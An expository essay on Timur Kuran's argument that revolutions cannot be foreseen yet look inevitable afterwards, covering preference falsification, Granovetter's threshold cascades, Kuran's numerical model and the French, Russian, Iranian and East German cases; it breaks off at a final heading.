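# Kuran's Argument That Revolutions Cannot Be Foreseen and Later Look Inevitable

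## Preferences, thresholds and cascades

The economist Timur Kuran has argued since the late 1980s that revolutions take almost everyone by surprise, often including the people who lead them, and will continue to. In his account, people who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence misleads others about how widespread the discontent is. A government that most of its subjects want gone can therefore look secure until a small event sends a few people into the streets and others see them and follow. Once the danger has passed, people talk openly about grievances they had kept to themselves, and the revolution starts to look inevitable.

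Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied this argument to the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. The main rival view is that revolutions result from slowly developing conditions, such as state finances, war and relations between classes, which an observer can in principle measure in advance.

### What people want and what they show

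A person's private preference is what they would choose in a secret ballot. Their public preference is the position they take where others can see it. Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from the private one because of social or political pressure. In its synopsis of Kuran's 1995 book on the subject, the bookseller Powell's gives the example of a dinner guest who finds the food bland but tells the host it is delicious.

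The dinner guest is a useful first example because the guest risks nothing worse than an awkward evening. The pressure to falsify a preference can come from secret police, but it can equally come from neighbours, colleagues or a host. Preference falsification is narrower than lying, since someone who gives a false age has lied but has not misstated a preference.

In Kuran's model, a person deciding what public stand to take weighs its effect on their reputation against the discomfort of taking a stand they do not believe in. Kuran leaves out whether the government would change, which one might expect to matter most, because one person's public stand has almost no effect on that. Even a person who hates the regime therefore decides mainly by the personal consequences of speaking up. In most theories of revolution, by contrast, people act because they hope for a better order.

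Preference falsification can hide support for a regime as well as opposition to it. According to Kuran, the crowds that marched through Iran's cities calling for the Shah's death included many people who had done very well under him and had everything to lose from rule by clerics. He reads this as a sign that some marchers were hiding a preference for the old regime. This evidence is only suggestive, since people do turn against governments that have enriched them.

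The definition relies on a secret ballot, which the governments in question do not hold, or do not hold honestly, so nobody has recorded the quantity that matters most. People's claims about how they voted can be checked only where there is an honest count. Kuran points to surveys taken after elections, in which more people claim to have voted for the winner than did, though poor memory may account for part of that gap.

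### When people join in

The vocabulary of thresholds comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. He adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had modelled people leaving a neighbourhood as others of their own colour left. Somebody with a threshold of zero will riot alone, while somebody with a threshold of 80% waits until nearly everyone else has started. The threshold is the point at which joining begins to have a net benefit for that person. Joining a riot becomes less risky as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one member.

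The same definition also applies to more ordinary behaviour. People who want to leave a dull lecture stay until enough others have left, and they differ in how many that takes. Teachers without tenure will probably want to see more colleagues on strike before they join than teachers with tenure will.

A person's threshold depends on private preference, but also on fear, temperament and what the person stands to lose. Two clerks may detest a government equally, yet one may join a march after seeing a hundred people in it, while the other, who has children and lives in a state flat, may need to see half the city marching. Granovetter's own illustration comes from David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think it right to steal cars and did not much want to, but they joined in once others had, because they would have lost standing in the group by refusing. Thresholds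 also vary with the situation, so the same person may have one threshold for a lawful march on a Sunday and a very different one for a march that soldiers have orders to stop.

The basic model assumes that each person switches only once as more people join. A diner who avoids both empty restaurants and ones so full that the wait would be too long switches twice, and describing such people requires a more complicated model.

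### Two crowds of a hundred

In a cascade, each person who joins raises the number of participants to the next person's threshold. Kuran usually calls this a bandwagon. Granovetter used a simple numerical example to show how much a cascade can depend on a single person.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

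If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else sees only one rioter and needs to see at least two.

| People already rioting | People whose threshold is met, first crowd | People whose threshold is met, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| … | … | … |
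| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The riot grows as long as the number of people whose threshold is met exceeds the number already rioting. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, write that in general a cascade reaches everyone only if this inequality holds at every level from zero participants to one short of the whole group, and that it stops at the first level where the inequality fails. In the second crowd, it fails only at one rioter. Granovetter wrote the same rule as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

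The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so neither someone reading survey averages nor a shrewd observer in the square could tell the two apart. A group with a lower average threshold can even act less. Macy and Evtushenko imagine a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. These people are far readier to act than either of Granovetter's crowds, but they do nothing because nobody will go first.

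The second crowd's calm is also less stable than it looks. If any one of the 99 bystanders throws a stone, perhaps because they are drunk or confused, two people are rioting. That is enough for the people with threshold 2 to join, and each higher threshold is then met in turn until all 100 people are rioting.

Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first event as the work of a crowd of radicals, and the second as the work of a lone troublemaker watched by "a group of solid citizens." Both reports would explain the event by the character of the people involved, and both would be wrong, since 99 of the 100 people are the same in each crowd. What a group did is therefore weak evidence of what its members were like, for historians of revolutions as much as for reporters.

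Granovetter's example proves that such a thing can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. Macy and Evtushenko call the evenly spaced ladder of thresholds "empirically implausible" and show that a little randomness in each person's behaviour changes how fragile the outcome is. Granovetter wanted a case simple enough for the reader to see the mechanism, and did not claim that real crowds look like this.

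Unlike Kuran's citizens, the people in Granovetter's square can count the rioters correctly, and only an outsider who knows just the averages is uninformed. Granovetter did consider concealment, however. Women in a village may take up birth control in secret because they fear the reputation of being among the first. Others who would gladly follow do not, because they cannot see that the number they were waiting for has already been reached. He called this pluralistic ignorance, a term he took from the sociologist Robert Merton. Kuran's citizens hide a wish rather than an act, but the effect is much the same. Nobody knows everyone's thresholds, and by hiding their own views people lead one another to underestimate how many would join.

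### What Kuran counts as a revolution

Kuran defines a revolution as a fundamental change in the social order that happens quickly, through a massive shift in the political views that people express. This definition excludes coups that replace one set of leaders with another, with no popular participation and little effect on the social order. It also excludes slow reforms, however deep they eventually go.

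Kuran's definition depends on what people express, so a country could have a revolution without anyone changing their mind, as long as enough citizens stopped hiding their private preferences.

People can disagree about whether a change is fundamental, and Kuran leaves that judgment to the society concerned at the time. For Iran, he asks whether Iranians in the winter of 1978–79 saw the end of the monarchy as a fundamental change. This is his reply to people who say that Iran had no real revolution because Iranians were as oppressed afterwards as before.

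Kuran treats long civil wars differently from coups. He thinks his framework could cover such wars "with suitable refinements", but he sets them aside because their conflict shows itself gradually. He compares his approach to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks, and says he will look only at revolutions that nobody anticipated. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but his cases cannot show how common surprise is, because he chose them for being surprising. To estimate what proportion of revolutions are surprises, a researcher would need a list compiled without regard to whether anyone foresaw them.

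### The texts

*Sparks and prairie fires* appeared in the journal *Public Choice* in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, and Kuran had presented it at a conference the year before, so he cannot have built the theory to fit the events that made it famous. The article also illustrates how hard it is to judge which regimes will last. In it Kuran repeats the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that very badly run regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely as long as their ruling elites stay united, but Albania's communists lost power in 1992.

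Two articles on Eastern Europe followed in 1991. Kuran's *The East European Revolution of 1989* (1991), subtitled "Is It Surprising that We Were Surprised?", is a five-page article in the *American Economic Review*. Kuran's longer *Now out of Never* (1991), published in *World Politics* that October, uses Czechoslovakia, East Germany and their neighbours as its cases, whereas the article before these two had used France, Russia and Iran.

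In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on prediction in the social sciences. It included *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995), papers by the sociologists Charles Tilly and Randall Collins, the latter on the Soviet collapse, and three comments by other scholars. Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, published the same year by Harvard University Press, applies preference falsification well beyond revolutions. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, he wrote in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, for Project Syndicate, that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression stops people from voicing their political preferences.

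### Three claims

Readers tend to take all this as one thesis, that revolutions are unpredictable. Kuran makes at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

Kuran claims that nobody can know when a revolution will come, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can see trouble ahead. He grants that the Russian Revolution was "not totally unexpected", because there had been a revolution in 1905 and strikes and peasant risings since, and neither friends nor enemies of the Tsar thought him fully secure. But people could not see how near the end was. Refuting Kuran's claim would require showing that information available beforehand could have identified the time, or at least narrowed it usefully.

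In the abstract of *Now out of Never*, Kuran also predicts from his theory that revolutions "will inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". This forecast assumes that nobody will find a way to detect the preferences people conceal, which past failures to foresee revolutions cannot establish. In 1989 Kuran was less sure of that assumption. He ended *Sparks and prairie fires* by suggesting that survey work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, might soon make it possible to track how close a society was to revolution, though he warned that announcing the result could set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it. In 1995 he published a paper titled *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*.

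The remaining claim is that after a revolution succeeds, people come to see it as bound to happen. This could hold even for a revolution that many people had forecast. The New Republic's review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* quotes a Hungarian who said, a year after the change of regime, that "you can't find a Communist anywhere". People who revise their own pasts in this way leave historians with a record in which the old government seems never to have had any supporters.

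A revolution can look inevitable afterwards whether or not it was. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian on whom Kuran relies most, thought that the French Revolution took the world by surprise and was also the inevitable outcome of a long gestation. These views are compatible, just as a dam can be certain to fail without any sign of when. Kuran goes further and holds that a revolution can look inevitable even if it would not have happened without some lucky circumstances.

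## Kuran's case that the timing cannot be foreseen

Kuran bases his argument about timing on a small mathematical model in *Sparks and prairie fires*. In the model, a country one modest push from revolution can look as calm as a country nowhere near it.

### How a citizen picks a side

Kuran represents politics as a line from 0 to 1, with the government at 0 and the opposition at 1. A citizen's private preference, x, is a point on that line. Someone at 0.9 wants nearly everything the opposition wants, and someone at 0.5 wants a compromise. The citizen's public preference, y, is the position they claim to hold. Kuran assumes that both camps treat independents so harshly that everyone claims either 0 or 1.

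Kuran's model keeps the two camps' programmes fixed because, he argues, a government losing support quickly cannot change course convincingly. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers. But nobody would have believed him if he had suddenly promised to govern by the principles of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition.

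Each citizen chooses whichever y gives the higher value of

V = R(y) + N(y|x)

R(y) stands for reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments that a public stand brings. It rises with the share of people who take the same stand, since members of a large movement can give one another more company and support. N(y|x) stands for integrity, which is highest when people claim the position they really hold and falls as their public and private positions diverge. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, to a degree that varies with the person and the context. The 1989 model leaves out this variation. Its citizens face the same rewards and dislike pretence equally, so they choose differently only because their private preferences differ.

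Since people choose without knowing what everyone else will do, the reputational reward depends on the expected opposition share, Se. If everyone takes a side, the expected government share is 1 − Se. Writing f for the reward that comes with supporting the government and F for the reward that comes with supporting the opposition, the citizen compares two sums:

- for the government, f(1 − Se) + N(1 − x)
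- for the opposition, F(Se) + N(x)

As an invented example, let integrity be worth up to 10 points, so that N(z) = 10z, and let the rewards be f(s) = 3 + 10s for supporting the government and F(S) = 2 + 10S for supporting the opposition. Suppose a teacher's private preference is 0.9. If she expects nobody to support the opposition, siding with the government is worth 13 + 1 = 14 points to her and siding with the opposition is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so she claims to be loyal. If she expects a fifth of the country to support the opposition, the government is worth 11 + 1 = 12 and the opposition 4 + 9 = 13, so she changes sides, even though her opinion of the government is the same.

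With these numbers, a citizen is indifferent between the two sides when x = 1.05 − Se. Kuran calls this kind of curve the threshold function and writes it x(Se). At each expected opposition share, people whose private preference is above the curve side with the opposition. The teacher's threshold in Granovetter's sense is therefore 0.15, except that she responds to the share she expects rather than to a crowd she can count.

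The integrity term separates Kuran's theory from an earlier one by Tullock. People ignore the public benefits of a revolution in both theories, but in Tullock's they care only about rewards. On Tullock's account, the Shah's supporters should all have deserted him as soon as Khomeini's side offered them more. Kuran points out that they left at different times, and that some held out at great personal risk even after the Shah had fallen. In Kuran's model, the people who privately like a ruler most are the last to leave.

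### From expected to actual opposition

Once the threshold function has settled who joins at a given expectation, the actual opposition share S depends on how many such people there are:

S = g(x(Se))

Here g(x) is the share of the population whose private preference lies above x. Kuran weights this share by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. An opposition share of 0.2 may therefore represent far fewer than a fifth of the people, and a small but influential minority could carry out a revolution.

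In Kuran's starting example, suppose people expect 70% of the country to support the opposition. Everyone with a private preference above 0.5 would then join, but only 20% of the population are that discontented. Because the opposition is much smaller than expected, people lower their expectations and still fewer join, until nobody is left. If people expect no opposition in the first place, there is none, and they have no reason to change their minds. An expectation that brings about exactly what people expected is an equilibrium, and zero is the only one in this example.

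An equilibrium in this sense means only that the balance of publicly expressed opinion has stopped moving, though every citizen might still want some change.

Kuran then changes the example in steps. First, more people come to favour the opposition privately, perhaps after an economic downturn or because television has shown them how other countries live. This creates a tipping point at an expected opposition share of 50%. If the expected share is below that, it falls back to zero. If something pushes it above, more people join than expected, and expectations keep rising until 80% of the country supports the opposition.

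Next, the opposition also becomes better at rewarding its supporters, for example with money from abroad. The tipping point falls to 0.2, and a revolt that passes it now ends with everyone in the opposition. In a further version, private discontent grows again until a fifth of the population wants exactly what the opposition wants, but the tipping point falls only a little, to 0.15.

| Society | Opposition share now | Tipping point | Share after a revolt | Revolutionary potential |
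|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| More private discontent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| More discontent and better rewards from the opposition | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a fifth of people wholly for the opposition | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |

The last column is Kuran's measure of how explosive a society is. He takes the size of the shift a revolt would bring, subtracts the push needed to start it, and divides by the largest possible shift. When the opposition starts at zero, the largest possible shift is 1, so the three unstable societies score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The starting example scores 0 because it has no other equilibrium to move to.

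Revolutionary potential is not a probability. It does not account for how often pushes of a given size occur, and it combines the size of a revolt with the ease of starting one. A society with a tipping point of 0.3 and a revolt that would end at 0.6 also has a potential of 0.3, though it needs a much smaller push than the society in the second row.

### What can start a revolt

In the society in the last row, a fifth of the people want a change of regime above all else, yet nobody protests. With the invented numbers, someone with a private preference of 1 who expects to be alone in opposing the government gets 13 points from siding with it and 12 from siding with the opposition. If every citizen held this view and expected to be alone, they would all publicly support a government that none of them wanted, even though the tipping point would be only 0.05.

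Kuran concludes that growing discontent cannot start a revolution but can create the conditions in which a change in expectations can start one. In the society with a tipping point of 0.2, convincing people that slightly more than a fifth of the country already supports the opposition is enough to make everyone else join. In the starting example no such claim would work, because too few people are discontented to make it true.

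A change in rewards can both make a revolt possible and start it. Suppose, in the invented numbers, that private preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then S = Se − 0.05, so the actual opposition is always a little smaller than people expect and shrinks to nothing. If the government's rewards then fall by 2 points, perhaps because the police have stopped making arrests, the relation becomes S = Se + 0.05. Even when people expect nobody in the streets, 5% of the population comes out. When people see them and expect 5%, another 5% joins, and so on until everyone has joined, though nobody's private preference has changed.

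Before the rewards fell, this society had a revolutionary potential of 0 because its only equilibrium was the calm one. Revolutionary potential measures how vulnerable a society is to a change in expectations while rewards and private preferences stay fixed. Although the example is contrived, with preferences and rewards arranged so that a small change affects everyone, it shows that a small change in policing can bring everyone out to protest even in a society with a potential of 0.

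A change in rewards does not always have such a large effect. If the opposition in Kuran's starting example becomes much better at rewarding its supporters, while private preferences stay the same, the opposition share rises from 0 to 0.05 and stops there because too few people are discontented enough to follow the first joiners. That society does acquire a tipping point of 0.25 and a potential of 0.75.

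Kuran's conclusion about discontent is also less general than he suggests. It holds where the penalties deter even the most committed citizen from going first. Where a few citizens already oppose the government openly, as in the society that stopped at 0.05, their number depends on how many people feel strongly enough to accept the penalties. Growing discontent then directly increases open opposition, and with enough of it the calm state could not last. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), which extends the model to several countries, describes how a small change can remove both the calm equilibrium and the tipping point, so that large protests erupt.

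Kuran's historical evidence against discontent as a sufficient cause of revolution is mixed. In the Marxist theory, changes in production create the grievances that overturn a social order. Kuran objects that this would have brought communist revolutions to the early industrial countries of Europe, whereas the first successful one came in backward Russia. Against the theory that people revolt when their lives fall short of their expectations, he cites a 1972 study of France by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence from 1830 to 1960. Most collective violence falls far short of revolution, so the French finding is evidence about protest in general. It counts against the idea that hardship automatically produces protest, which Kuran needs to reject.

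Kuran's cases in which the penalties for dissent fell are more relevant. Tocqueville noted that the French Revolution drew much of its strength from districts near Paris where peasants had long been freer and better off than elsewhere. In Iran, the Shah wanted to avoid seeming to give in to US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign, so he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military courts. He then wavered over using force against the growing crowds, perhaps, Kuran suggests, because cancer treatment had affected his judgment. The reforms were popular, so they should have helped the Shah if grievances drove revolutions. In Kuran's model, they made joining the opposition less risky.

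### From hidden preferences to unforeseeable timing

The opposition share is 0 in all four societies in the table, so an observer who can see only public behaviour cannot tell a potential of 0 from one of 0.85. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know the distribution of private preferences and the rewards that people expect for taking each side. Citizens keep their preferences to themselves, and the expected rewards depend partly on how the police and the neighbours would behave in a situation that has not yet arisen.

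Living in the country does not make a revolution much easier to foresee. A citizen knows their own preference and perhaps those of relatives and close friends, which is a poor basis for estimating everyone else's. Kuran notes that a citizen could in principle conduct a poll, but would have to pay for it while most of the benefit went to others. The government has the money for polls, but people have the most reason to lie to it.

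Even scholars who look back at a revolution lack this information. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which discusses the Tunisian revolution, acknowledges that without access to the distribution of individual thresholds, economists have to rely on economy-wide variables, which leave out how people influence one another.

Even someone who knew a society's revolutionary potential could not predict the date of a revolution, because the event that sets it off might come tomorrow or in ten years. In a passage from his 1995 book, reprinted in the blog post *politics i am told i should read* (2021), Kuran says that we can never know exactly how people will interpret a given event. A rise in the price of bread may lead to grumbling one year and a march the next. So the timing cannot be foreseen, in his view, because people conceal their real views, which hides how close a society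 is to its tipping point, and because nobody can predict the event that will push it past that point.

Kuran's account of leadership somewhat weakens the first part of this argument. He says revolutionary leaders are exceptionally good at detecting a regime's weakness. They publicise hidden discontent to raise the share of people expected to join the opposition, try to change what people privately want, and arrange rewards for those who join. In 1974 Khomeini turned down an Iraqi offer to work together against the Shah, saying that there was a right time for everything. If he read the situation correctly, at least one person could see the danger. Kuran answers that a leader needs only to sense that discontent is widespread, much as an entrepreneur senses that a product will sell without knowing how many people will buy it. The leader then learns from the revolution itself how widespread the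 discontent was.

Kuran also concedes that observers can identify countries that are relatively likely to have a revolution. Some of the causes in his model are visible, such as a defeat in war, a foreign subsidy for the opposition or a relaxation of censorship, and a country where several of these coincide is at greater risk than one with none. Similarly, an insurer can know that wooden houses burn more often than brick ones without knowing which house will burn this year.

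### France, Russia and Iran

To show that people failed to foresee the revolutions he discusses, Kuran relies mainly on statements participants and officials made shortly beforehand. For France his source is Tocqueville, who worked from documents written before 1789. Louis XVI had no idea an uprising was coming, and he considered the middle class, which would lead it, his strongest support. The aristocrats were more worried about the king encroaching on their political rights. Riots were common, but the rioters kept violence minimal and stayed away from certain parts of the city, so the authorities saw the riots as a tolerable way for people to let off steam.

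Kuran adds that even Frederick the Great of Prussia, famous for his political judgment, did not foresee trouble in France. Frederick died in August 1786, almost three years before the Bastille fell, so his failure is weak evidence about how things looked just before the revolution.

The Russian statements were made closer to the event. Kuran reports that Lenin, lecturing in Switzerland at the start of 1917, did not expect people his age to live to see the great upheaval in Russia. Lenin predicted revolution in Europe in the same lecture, so he was wrong only about the timing. The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks in Petrograd, the two wings of Russian Marxism, were no better prepared. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled London that there had been some disorders, "but nothing serious". A day later the Tsarina blamed the general strike on hooligans who, she thought, would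 probably have stayed home if the weather had been very cold.

Most of these people were relying on the army. But the regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits, with less training and more sympathy for civilians. On 23 February, by the Russian calendar of the time, rumours of a food shortage had filled the streets with queues. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. These groups merged into a crowd that brought down the Romanovs within four days, as the new regiments disintegrated when they met it.

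Kuran reports more about Iran, his most important case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, the CIA completed a study that described Iran as an island of stability. Demonstrations had already begun, but the study treated them as minor disturbances the police could handle. In June 1978 the Shah and the leaders of the Tudeh, the pro-Soviet communist party, still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe.

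Khomeini said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. The search may have been ordinary prudence, but his private remarks are stronger evidence that he had doubts, since he had no obvious reason to discourage his associates.

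Some of Kuran's other evidence from Iran is weaker. The Soviet Union supported the Shah until his last weeks in power, and Kuran infers that it expected him to survive. But a government may keep backing a ruler it expects to fall, because it has nobody better to back or does not want to hasten the end. Kuran also reports that the Empress Farah asked in May 1978 who Khomeini was. It would be remarkable if she did not know, because Khomeini had led protests in 1963 serious enough that the Shah exiled him the next year.

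### East Germany

To find out whether the revolution of 1989 had surprised ordinary people, Kuran asked Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, director of the Allensbach Institute, to add a question to a survey of political opinion in East Germany. The institute carried out the survey between 17 February and 15 March 1990, starting just over three months after the Berlin Wall opened. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran cites the survey to support his claim that the revolution surprised participants as well as observers.

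The respondents recalled their expectations after they knew the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it, so such a survey is more likely to understate surprise than to exaggerate it. But it cannot show why people were surprised.

East Germany's public record before 1989 would have misled almost anyone. In June 1953 the authorities put down a revolt of half a million people by force. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989, when the citizens of Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays. More than 300,000 people turned out on 6 November, a few days before the Wall fell. The protest movement had started years earlier with no hope of toppling the regime, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*, and wanted above all to make East Germany live up to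 its own ideals.

The historian Jens Gieseke (2015) writes that the picture of East German opinion is still puzzling. East Germans seem to have kept quiet for a very long time, compared with the lively protest culture in Poland or the gradual change of system in Hungary, and then to have set about overthrowing the regime with determination. This fits Kuran's account, but Gieseke argues that historians still need to find out what the silent majority thought before it acted.

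In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern used a representative 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents and found that political discontent, but not economic discontent, was a major cause of taking part in the protests. This complicates Kuran's account, but it does not contradict his claim that discontent cannot start a revolt, because in his model too the most discontented people join first. A survey of who joined cannot show why they joined in October rather than in May.

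In a reply to Lohmann, Opp reports that two 1990 surveys suggest East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If they did so at the time, the revolution's success cannot have astonished them as much as Kuran's account suggests, and his assumption that people ignore the effect of their own participation on the outcome is also in doubt. But the protesters answered after the revolution had succeeded, and hindsight may have raised the chances they remembered giving themselves, so neither survey can settle what people expected in the summer of 1989.

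### Other explanations of surprise

Even if a revolution surprises everyone, people may not have been hiding their preferences. The rioters in Granovetter's threshold model hide nothing, but an outsider can still be wrong about what they will do if nobody has a full list of their thresholds.

People may also have changed their minds quickly. An East German who honestly supported the government in the spring of 1989 might have honestly opposed it by November, after watching thousands of fellow citizens leave the country. Observers who judged that person's private preference correctly in the spring would still have been wrong about the autumn. Someone who had only pretended to support the government all along would have looked the same to them.

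Some surprises happen because people neglect information that nobody hid. The Tsar's government knew which regiments it had sent to the front and that untrained recruits had replaced them. An official who had considered what those recruits would do when they met a crowd of civilians might have foreseen some of what happened. The CIA's 1977 study may likewise have been poor analysis, in which case it is little evidence of how much a good study could have found.

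Rare events also surprise people who have made no mistake. Revolutions are uncommon, so a forecaster who predicts every year that a government will survive the next twelve months will nearly always be right. When a revolution does come, it will surprise the forecaster even if the estimate of the risk was accurate. Surprise at a single revolution therefore cannot show whether the experts misjudged the risk or were unlucky.

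To support his claim that people hid their views, Kuran needs evidence of what they privately thought before the revolution. For Iran, he reports that most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party when the Shah founded it four years before his fall, though many privately resented having to. He also reports that some senior officials criticised the lavish celebrations of the monarchy's 2,500th anniversary only among family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution, including Ayatollah Beheshti, had been restrained in their criticism until its eve, and some clerics had served in organisations linked to the government.

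Much of this evidence comes from accounts given after the Shah had gone. Kuran warns in a note that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals. A sincere supporter of the Shah and a secret opponent would have told the same story in 1980. The clerics' restraint is better evidence because contemporaries could observe it, but it shows only what the clerics said in public, not what they thought. Stronger evidence would have to date from before the revolution, such as the opinion surveys that some communist governments conducted and kept secret.

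## Kuran's case that revolutions look inevitable afterwards

Kuran ends *Sparks and prairie fires* by asking why scholars make revolutions look inevitable. By 1989 there were scores of books and articles on the fall of the Shah, and he knew of none that gave much weight to how much it had shocked almost everyone involved. He writes that nearly all of them suggest the revolution was inevitable and therefore predictable. This is his impression, as he did not count them.

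Kuran offers several explanations for why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Some concern the evidence a revolution leaves behind, which could mislead even a careful historian, and others concern how people think once they know the outcome.

### Grievances come into the open

Few people complain in public under a government they fear, but many do so at once when it falls. Kuran says that almost any writer "with a modicum of imagination" can use these newly visible conflicts to build an explanation of the revolution that fits almost any social theory.

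In Iran the movement against the Shah included clerics and Westernised intellectuals, nationalists and pro-Soviet communists, rich industrialists, bazaar merchants and factory workers. Historians can therefore support a religious explanation by quoting the clerics or a class explanation by quoting the workers, and the complaints they quote will be real either way. Much the same happened after 1989. An essay in the New York Review of Books on several histories of that year repeats one scholar's remark that nobody foresaw the events but everyone could explain them afterwards. It also cites the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski's "law of the infinite cornucopia", which holds that any event has an infinite number of explanations.

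A successful revolt can also make discontent look greater than it was. A citizen whose private preference is 0.1, for example, wants nearly everything the government wants. If he expects the whole country to side with the opposition, the invented numbers used earlier for the teacher make staying loyal worth 3 + 9 = 12 points to him and changing sides worth 12 + 1 = 13. He therefore joins the opposition, and a reporter in the square would count him as an enemy of the old regime.

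Comparisons between countries can also mislead, although Kuran does not spell this out. Suppose two countries have the same level of hidden discontent, and a chance event sets off a revolution in only one of them. People there start to talk about their grievances, while people in the other country stay quiet. A scholar who compares the two will find widespread discontent in the first and little in the second, and may wrongly conclude that a difference in discontent explains why only one had a revolution.

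### People rewrite their own pasts

After a revolution, it is safer to have joined the winning side early, so Kuran expects many people to claim that they lost faith in the old order, and first took a risk by opposing it, earlier than they did. People who served the old government say that it forced them to.

Revolutionary governments give their subjects good reason to do this. The French revolutionaries guillotined Danton and Robespierre, two of their own leaders. Iran's new rulers executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had joined the demonstrations against the Shah when that was still dangerous. Kuran attributes such purges to the leaders' fear that many of their supporters had privately preferred the old regime and would desert the new one just as quickly. People under that suspicion will want a record of early and sincere opposition to the old regime.

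Kuran argues that people looking back therefore overestimate how close the old society was to revolt. They also underestimate the chance of a counter-revolution, because supporters of the old order are now the ones who keep quiet.

Kuran has little evidence of how common this rewriting is. He cites Tocqueville's report that French people of all backgrounds tried to conceal what they had thought before 1789, and the surveys in which more voters claim to have backed the winner than actually did. He has no records of what particular people said before and after a revolution.

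The argument also weakens the support for Kuran's own theory, since much of his evidence that Iranians privately resented the Shah is testimony of this kind. The more of their resentment people backdated, the less hidden opposition there was before the revolt, and the more Iranians must have changed their minds during it.

### Two mental shortcuts

Kuran takes the rest of his explanation from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make hard judgments. One of these is the availability heuristic, in which people rely on the information that comes to mind most easily. After a revolution, facts that fit with its having happened become prominent and other facts fade. Which facts seem to fit depends on the theory a historian already holds.

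Marxist historians of 1917 notice the many strikes of the preceding decades and infer that a workers' revolution was building up. According to Kuran, they tend to overlook how much rarer strikes were in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that, as well as the wave of nationalist support for the Tsar that came with the war. His point about strikes is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier decade included the revolution of 1905, and most periods would look quiet beside it. Earlier in the article, he also says that there were numerous strikes and peasant uprisings in the years before 1917.

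His Iranian example is better. Some writers trace the revolution to disappointment when oil revenues fell after 1975. Kuran replies that there were always groups in Iran who felt left behind in the 1960s and 1970s. He adds that the economic shocks of the 1970s also severely harmed groups in Turkey, Brazil and India, but none of those countries had a revolution. If the hardship was similar in all four countries, it cannot be enough to cause a revolution, though it may still have made one more likely. To find out, a researcher would have to compare countries that suffered the shocks with countries that escaped them, and Kuran does not give the figures on hardship that this would require.

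People who use the representativeness heuristic judge by resemblance, so they expect a cause to look like its effect. A revolution is enormous, so a hesitant ruler or a run of coincidences seems too small to have caused it. If one country has a revolution and another does not, historians look for a great force at work only in the first. Such a force would be hard to miss, so it seems that people at the time should have seen the revolution coming.

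Kuran uses the two shortcuts to explain Tullock's observation that writers on revolutions dwell on what people hoped for their country and neglect what those people stood to gain or lose personally. Ending a corrupt regime seems a more fitting reason for a revolution than hoping for a job. Memoirs do little to correct this, because revolutionaries who write them tend to leave out their selfish motives.

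This part of the argument does not require anyone to have hidden a preference. The same shortcuts would distort accounts of a stock market crash or of Granovetter's riot. Kuran also relied on experiments with other people and extended their results to historians, whom he did not test.

### The Gurkhas and President Nixon

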